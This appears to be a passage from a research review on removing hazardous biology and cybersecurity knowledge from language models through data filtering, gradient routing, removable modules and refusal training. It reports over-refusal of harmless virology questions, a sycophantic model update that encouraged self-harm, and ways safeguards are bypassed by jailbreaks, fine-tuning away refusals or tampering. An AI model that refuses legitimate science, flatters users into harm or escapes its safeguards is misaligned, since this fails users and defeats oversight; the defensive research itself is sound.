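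Absorption did not occur in DEMix, an earlier design that gives each kind of text its own feed-forward block and activates only one block at a time. DEMix treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary stories, so the ordinary block learned about forests while the forest block was inactive. Deleting the forest block therefore did not remove the knowledge. This supports the explanation that absorption requires the removable part to be active while the model learns from unlabelled text.

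### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which blocks the gradient in a different place. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 2 through an incoming weight of 3, so its activation is 6. Its outgoing weight is 0.5, so it adds 3 to the layer's output. Suppose also that the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, and that this neuron should not learn from the current text.

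| Gradient | Ordinary training | Cloud and colleagues | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the incoming weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| For the outgoing weight | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Passed back to earlier layers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Cloud and colleagues block the gradient at the neuron's activation. This still lets the outgoing weight learn from the text, and it deprives earlier layers of a signal they need to learn properly. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the ones for protected weights. It does this in every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues block gradients only in some layers.

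In their main experiments, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its 2,048 or 4,096 feed-forward neurons. They then treated the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as part of the forget domain changes only the reserved weights.
- For some text that is clearly about other things, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
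- The remaining text trains the whole network as usual, and any unlabelled text from the forget domain falls into this group.

The first experiment used the same English and Spanish children's stories as the filtering tests. When 1% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, a model with 64 million weights trained with SGTM was, after removal, almost as poor at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. The SGTM model also learned English more slowly, finishing at about the level that the model with the imperfect filter had reached after 80% of its training.

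Shilov and colleagues also varied how much Spanish the labels caught and how much English they wrongly marked as Spanish. Filtering could match SGTM only when the labels caught all the Spanish. SGTM's advantage was particularly large when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of it.

To measure how much Spanish still reached the rest of the network, the researchers trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount that gave an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model:

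leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM model's data

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, but the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, was about 0.007. With filtering, leakage is always 1, because an unlabelled token has its full effect.

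Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it was between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. If this trend continued, gradient routing would ease the worry that larger models learn more from the text a filter misses. But even the largest of these models is tiny. The leakage figures may also be too low, because the researchers left out the correction for very low token probabilities that they used in their other tests.

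They also tested for absorption directly. They gave a trained SGTM model unlabelled stories, without blocking any gradients, and measured how strongly each story would change each part of the network relative to that part's size. Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved weights, and English stories mostly affected the others. But this model had trained with perfect labels, so the test shows that further Spanish text mostly affects an established Spanish part, not that such a part forms easily when labels are patchy.

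### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The experiment on Wikipedia used more realistic labels. An automatic classifier had assigned each article a topic, and articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles labelled as medicine or chemistry could still contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and Earth and environment.

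The table shows how much less training compute, as a percentage, the unfiltered model would need to match each model. A negative figure means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It damaged knowledge of related sciences less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the same compute on fewer subjects. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, since it corresponds to less compute than even the smallest comparison model was trained with. The researchers found a similar pattern when they removed articles about military subjects instead.

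SGTM also did well in the tampering test. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. Part of this resistance may have come from the SGTM model being slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at a similar level of general knowledge, it resisted retraining about as long as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, which they took as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

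Deletion can also appear to work well because the model never learned the material properly. With the settings used in these comparisons, the SGTM model was poor at biology even before deletion, and an unfiltered model could have reached the same level with 85% less compute. The reserved weights therefore did not hold everything an ordinary model would have learned from the same articles.

The researchers then reserved more neurons and let biology text change some of the shared weights. The figure for biology was now 30% before deletion and 88% after. This removed less biology knowledge than filtering does, but it is better evidence of localisation, because the model had learned a good deal of biology and lost most of it when the researchers deleted the reserved part.

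### A removable module for each subject

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They added one small module per subject to every feed-forward layer, alongside a large core that is always active:

output of the layer = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the core works both with and without the modules.

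Letting the core learn some virology makes removal less complete, but isolating the topic entirely worsens the network's general performance. Roland and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a collection of children's stories with labelled topics. They expressed each result as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. When the core never learned from stories on the removable topics, the ratio was 0.90 for general stories and 0.69 for topics whose module had been deleted. When the core always learned from those stories, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Even 0.69 is high for deleted topics, presumably because training on the other stories gave the core most of what it needed to predict them.

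The next table compares methods on these stories. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget domain.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
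| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. The adapters appear to remove more, but the model with adapters was also noticeably worse at general stories.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. The other 16 billion tokens were web pages, code and general scientific papers. Including general papers made a module less likely to learn only the layout of a scientific paper.

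For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models, one without any of the four subjects and four with one subject each. A single GRAM model, trained once, came close to all five when different modules were switched on. Its compute ratio on virology was about 0.98 with the virology module on. With that module off, it resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of virology roughly as well as a filtered model did, while the same fine-tuning removed most of MaxEnt's effect.

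### Comparison with LoRA adapters

A simpler approach worked about as well in that experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general text alone, froze its weights, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Labelled virology text never changes the frozen weights, so deleting the virology adapter restores the filtered model exactly. An adapter may not learn a subject well so late in training. The adapters did in this experiment, but the researchers point out that small specialist datasets suit LoRA.

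In a further test on a model with 100 million weights, the researchers trained LoRA adapters with GRAM's procedure and small feed-forward modules with the adapters' procedure. The results depended on the procedure, which determines when and where the model learns from each text, and hardly at all on the kind of module.

GRAM did better than the adapters when all four modules were switched on together. The model was then as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. Switching on all four adapters made the model worse at every subject. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better.

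The other situation was a test with half the labels missing, which used models with 400 million weights. GRAM switched on every module for the unlabelled text and trained the whole network on it, whereas LoRA and filtering had to treat that text as general. With all the specialist modules deleted, the average compute ratio for the four subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96) than with filtering (0.99).

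Absorption is the likely explanation, although the researchers have not tested it directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get this result. They split the data without regard to its content, so the labelled half gave each module a representative sample of its subject. If a real classifier failed to label a whole branch of virology, the module might lack the features needed to absorb that text.

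### Larger models and later training

GRAM and the LoRA adapters gave results close to those of filtering at all seven model sizes that Roland and colleagues tested, from 50 million to five billion weights. As with filtering, their gap to an unfiltered model therefore widened with size. However, Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects in absolute terms.

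A five-billion-weight model trained with GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients rather than to the model's size. No one has tested GRAM at the scale of the largest commercial models, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used it in its production models.

They also did not test what happens when developers turn such a model into an assistant. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, could strengthen or weaken the separation. If the instruction-tuning text contains unlabelled virology, the core could learn some of it.

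The best evidence on later training comes from a different method. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with already trained mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers are divided into experts. They copied the experts that were used more for hazardous text than for general text, added the copies as new experts, and weakened the originals. They then continued training. Among the experts, hazardous text could change only the new ones and general text only the old ones, though both could change the part of the network that chooses between experts. The models also had to process general text without the new experts, so nothing in this training rewarded the old experts for keeping knowledge of the hazardous subject.

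Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than three points. Some knowledge remained in the old experts and in parts of the network that the training had not changed, so the researchers also applied a light version of RMU.

They then put the new experts back, fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary post-training data, and deleted the experts again. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. A score of 42.8% doesn't necessarily mean much of the knowledge had returned, because O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored almost as high on the same questions. With the best competing method, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

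This is encouraging for developers who want to fine-tune a model before release. It is weaker evidence about tampering, because the removable experts were present during the fine-tuning and could absorb hazardous knowledge. Someone who downloaded the model after those experts were deleted would train only the remaining weights.

### Whether the capability or the labels were separable

If deleting a module removes a model's knowledge of virology and leaves everything else intact, that knowledge is localised in the model's weights. It could still be diffuse in an ordinary model trained on the same text. Success with gradient routing therefore shows that a network can keep knowledge of a subject in one place, but provides very little evidence about where networks normally keep it.

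It also doesn't show that the subject has a natural boundary. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, separated knowledge along boundaries that had little to do with subjects. They trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly six million articles as a separate source. In every layer, 500 neurons were always active, and each article also activated a random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Articles on closely related subjects therefore used unrelated selections.

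No label marked which facts were specific to one article. Every article updated the shared neurons, and these updates tended to overwrite a fact that only one article stated. That article's own neurons had much less interference, so they learned the fact first and left the shared neurons little to learn.

To remove an article, the researchers used the neurons of the most similar other article instead of its own. The model then lost most of the facts that appeared only in that article but kept those that also appeared in others. The results closely matched those of retraining without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate.

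The model still got some facts right even though only the removed article had stated them. The retrained model also got these right, so Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a model can infer them from what it learned elsewhere. Deleting a virology module gives roughly the same model as filtering would have. So gradient routing can help with text that the labels missed, but not with anything a model can infer from general science.

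Cloud and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They accept that a filter might have to remove most of biology to be safe, but argue that gradient routing could in principle collect a narrower set of abilities in the removable part and leave the rest of biology intact. They add that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues likewise say that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate.

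The Wikipedia experiment gives this hope limited support. The SGTM model and the weakly filtered model both trained on the medical and chemistry articles, but the SGTM model ended up with less knowledge of biology. Its removable part had apparently absorbed knowledge based on the content of those articles rather than their labels. But the SGTM model also lost much more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the weakly filtered model. The removable part had probably absorbed some of those subjects too, and the researchers had no direct way to limit what it absorbed.

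Most of these experiments also measured how well a model predicts text about a subject, which favours separation by vocabulary. In example sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, deleting a module mainly raised the loss on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission" and barely affected ordinary words. Jin and colleagues did use WMDP, but its questions also test specialist knowledge more than general laboratory skills, which a model can learn from text that nobody would label as virology.

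## What each answer means for removal in practice

A developer who wants to prevent misuse of a model can filter the training data, edit the finished model, train it with removable modules, or leave the knowledge in and restrict access to it. Which of these can work depends on where the capability is. The options also differ in how much useful scientific knowledge they take away, and from whom.

| Where the capability is | What could work | Cost in useful science |
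|---|---|---|
| Localised in data and weights | Filtering, modular training or editing | Small, mostly the hazardous topic itself |
| Localised in data, diffuse in weights | Filtering or modular training | The topic, plus harmless documents that the filter catches by mistake |
| Diffuse in data, localised in weights | Editing | Anything else that relies on the deleted part |
| Diffuse in both | Restricted access | Legitimate questions that the safeguards block |

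A capability that is localised in both the training data and the weights gives the developer the most options. Editing the weights takes the least compute because it needs no new pretraining, and the developer can wait to do it until tests show that the finished model is dangerous. But the edit has to delete the knowledge, not just hide it as RMU mostly did. Experiments on hazardous knowledge have not yet found a clear case of a capability localised in both.

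Specialist facts about biology may be localised in the data but diffuse in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues removed much of this knowledge by filtering the training data, whereas Bair and colleagues, who looked only at attention heads, found no small set of them that held it. In that case, the developer has to act before pretraining. A developer who discovers the problem later must pretrain again, or apply unlearning to the model and distil the result into a new network. Filtering removes the specialist knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter barely lowered scores on general tests, but those tests contain few of the questions such researchers would ask.

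If a capability is diffuse in the data but localised in the weights, filtering the data won't prevent it, but editing the weights might remove it. How much the edit damages other abilities depends on what else the deleted part does. Switching off the five attention heads that Llama needed for mathematics would hamper anyone using the model for quantitative science. The edit may also be easy to undo, because a model that learned the ability from ordinary text could presumably relearn it the same way, without hazardous documents.

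Skill at planning experiments and working out why they failed may well be diffuse in both the training data and the weights. Removing it would mean removing much of the model's knowledge of science, so restricting access is the only strategy that leaves a useful model. Usually the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that scan the conversation and block dangerous answers. The model keeps its scientific knowledge, but some legitimate users cannot access it. In one test described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), updating the classifiers to stop new attacks raised the rate of false alarms on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks training on more harmless biology can probably reduce this rate.

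Because a dangerous capability combines facts and skills, a developer may need more than one strategy. For example, the developer could filter specialist facts out of the training data and use classifiers to guard against misuse of the general skills.

### The dispute over frontier models

The published filtering experiments used fairly small models, and people disagree about whether the results apply to frontier models, the most capable of their time. In January 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that filtering is attractive because, if a model knows little about a dangerous topic, its developer need not worry about theft of the weights or about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

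But according to Wei, removing only the text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do in these fields, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these results. Even so, an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth it. If Wei is right, the capability that worries Anthropic is largely diffuse in the training data.

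*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence, since Anthropic had not published the experiments. It was unclear how sophisticated the filters were, whether the tests used textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed text. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replacing the removed documents with more general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer who skipped this step could overestimate how much harmless scientific knowledge a model has to lose through filtering.

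The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported at Anthropic was a fall of only 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, which someone could fairly call small. Wei and O'Brien also seem to have had different standards in mind. O'Brien's team tested whether a seven-billion-weight model knew specialist facts, whereas Anthropic wanted assurance that a far more capable model, possibly with search tools, could not help someone make a weapon. The facts could be localised in the data even if the broader ability is not. But without seeing the experiments, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its filters were good enough to settle the matter.

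One participant in the discussion said that Anthropic had already filtered some of this material out of Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the threshold at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's public documents do not settle whether this is true. On training data, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, which could include a weapons filter or just the removal of low-quality pages. Anthropic's public report also does not list filtering among the safeguards against weapons-related misuse. If Anthropic did filter the data, this did not put the model clearly below the threshold, because the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

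### What developers disclose about filtering

Anthropic has disclosed little more since. It describes the filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much later model, in the same few words. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, scores the company zero on disclosing how it processes its data, for what purpose and with what techniques. Anthropic says it withholds the purposes and techniques because they are proprietary.

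OpenAI disclosed slightly more about gpt-oss, the open model it released in 2025. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. But Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much compute the filtering used, so outsiders can rarely tell why a filter works or fails. They also cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found the gpt-oss filtering ineffective.

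Some later test results look consistent with that finding. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares one of the company's new models with several open models, including gpt-oss-120b and the unrelated Llama 4 Maverick.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40.7% | 27.3% |
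| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 25.0% | 15.9% |

This was not a controlled test of filtering, because the two models differ in design and training, gpt-oss reasoned at length before answering, and Meta may have filtered Maverick's data too. Without its filter, gpt-oss might have scored even higher.

The absolute score is more informative than the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model got about 40% on the same biology questions, so a model that gets 86% must either have learned much of the material tested or be able to infer it. However, WMDP leaves out the more hazardous information, which a narrow filter could have removed without changing the score much.

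Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published a more direct comparison. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

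The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous one, so general progress outweighed the loss from filtering. A modest effect is unsurprising because hacking relies on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

### Why web search weakens filtering

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but not what it can look up afterwards. Wei expected this problem to grow as models do more of their own research. Wei wrote that Anthropic had also tried to filter this kind of data, but that filtering did not give it enough assurance against misuse.

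Meta found that a search tool greatly improved models' answers to questions that usually require one particular scientific paper. The models had to write their own search queries, which is harder than using a passage supplied in the prompt, as models did in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The task was still easier than searching the web, because Meta had included every paper the questions were based on in the tool's library.

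O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could find and read the same text without a model. That argument is weaker if the model is much better than the person at using the text. In a small trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. All the participants made critical mistakes, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. It is also unclear from the trial how much of the help came from knowledge in the weights and how much from the model's skill at searching and combining sources.

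By autumn 2026, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers thought the paper had underestimated the problem because the team had been thinking of the chatbots of the time. The researcher compared it to programming, where people who already know how to code still get a lot of help from AI agents.

Filtering still helps when a model can search, if the other safeguards sometimes fail, because the model has to look up each missing fact and this gives a monitor more chances to notice. Some critics argue that search makes filtering redundant. Even with a perfect filter, they say, the developer would still need the model to refuse to look up dangerous information, or a monitor to stop it, and those safeguards would also protect an unfiltered model. This argument assumes that the safeguards are reliable.

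### Open and closed weights

Monitors and classifiers are only useful if the developer controls the computers that run the model. With closed weights, users send their requests to the developer, who can block answers, watch for misuse and correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

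Classifiers can make misuse of a closed model considerably harder. Anthropic held a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.

Users of an open model can skip the classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals. O'Brien therefore argued that Anthropic can debate the drawbacks of filtering only because its models have other safeguards. Developers of open models have no other lasting protection, so they need ways to stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge at all. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy, reproduced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that the policy's required tests of resistance to misuse might be difficult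 or impossible for a model with public weights to pass.

Filtering doesn't fully protect open models either, since users can supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning or in the prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who had second thoughts now worries that companies will treat filtering as a robust solution. If a capability is diffuse in the data, the developer may have to choose between accepting the risk and keeping the weights private. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use a model before publishing its weights, which can't be undone.

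Filtering also has some value for closed models, because anyone who steals the weights can use them without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic designed its security measures for Claude Opus 4 to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but did not require them to stop the most sophisticated state-backed groups. If those measures failed, a thief still could not extract knowledge that the model had never learned.

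### Versions for vetted users

A developer can also give different people different levels of access. Anthropic already exempts some customers from certain classifiers if their work requires it. Staff check that the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and has adequate security. Anthropic continues to monitor these customers and can turn the classifiers back on. This arrangement needs only one model, but the knowledge remains in its weights, so an unvetted user with a good enough jailbreak could reach it.

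O'Brien suggested keeping the knowledge out of the general model. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might match a first-year doctoral student's knowledge of biology. The other version, available only to registered users such as biologists, would be pretrained further on the text that the filter had removed. The success of Roland and colleagues' LoRA adapters suggests that adding specialist knowledge late can work, at least in small models.

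Modular training could produce more versions of a model from a single training run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run yields a model with one fixed set of abilities, and training a separate frontier model for each kind of user would cost too much. O'Brien's plan partly avoids this cost, since its two versions share most of their training. But someone who needed virology and nuclear physics would need a different version from someone who needed only virology. GRAM's four modules can each be switched on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could have a model with the virology module but without the cybersecurity one. Anthropic is not sure it will ever use the method in its products.

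Under all these arrangements, the scientists who most need the knowledge can keep it, while students, amateurs and researchers without a recognised institution are likely to lose it. The arrangements also depend on good vetting, because someone could get approval dishonestly or steal an approved customer's credentials, although Anthropic considers this unlikely.

### Marking knowledge instead of removing it

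A developer can teach a model to recognise hazardous text instead of keeping the text away from it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, introduced a method of this kind called Token Inoculation. They continued pretraining existing models on the papers that accompany WMDP, placing a special token in front of the more hazardous sentences. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse when it was absent. The developer never inserts the token in normal use, so the model should refuse.

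The reasoning is that hazardous and harmless virology questions look similar, and a model can tell them apart better if it knows the answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. The last column is an average over MMLU's biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
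| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Scores on WMDP can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Ordinary refusal training blocked almost everything hazardous but also made the model refuse many harmless questions. Token Inoculation was more selective. When the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, the Token Inoculation model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of the ordinary virology questions. The model with ordinary refusal training refused 48.2% of the ordinary virology questions.

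Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Models with more hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning tended to refuse more selectively (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). This fits Rathi and Radford's result that filtered models were poor at distinguishing one medical subject from another.

Token Inoculation does not require the knowledge to be localised in the weights, since nobody has to find or delete it. However, the developer has to keep the weights private. Users who typed the special token into a question did not get more hazardous answers, but the researchers did not try to protect against someone with the weights, who would have a model deliberately trained on hazardous answers.
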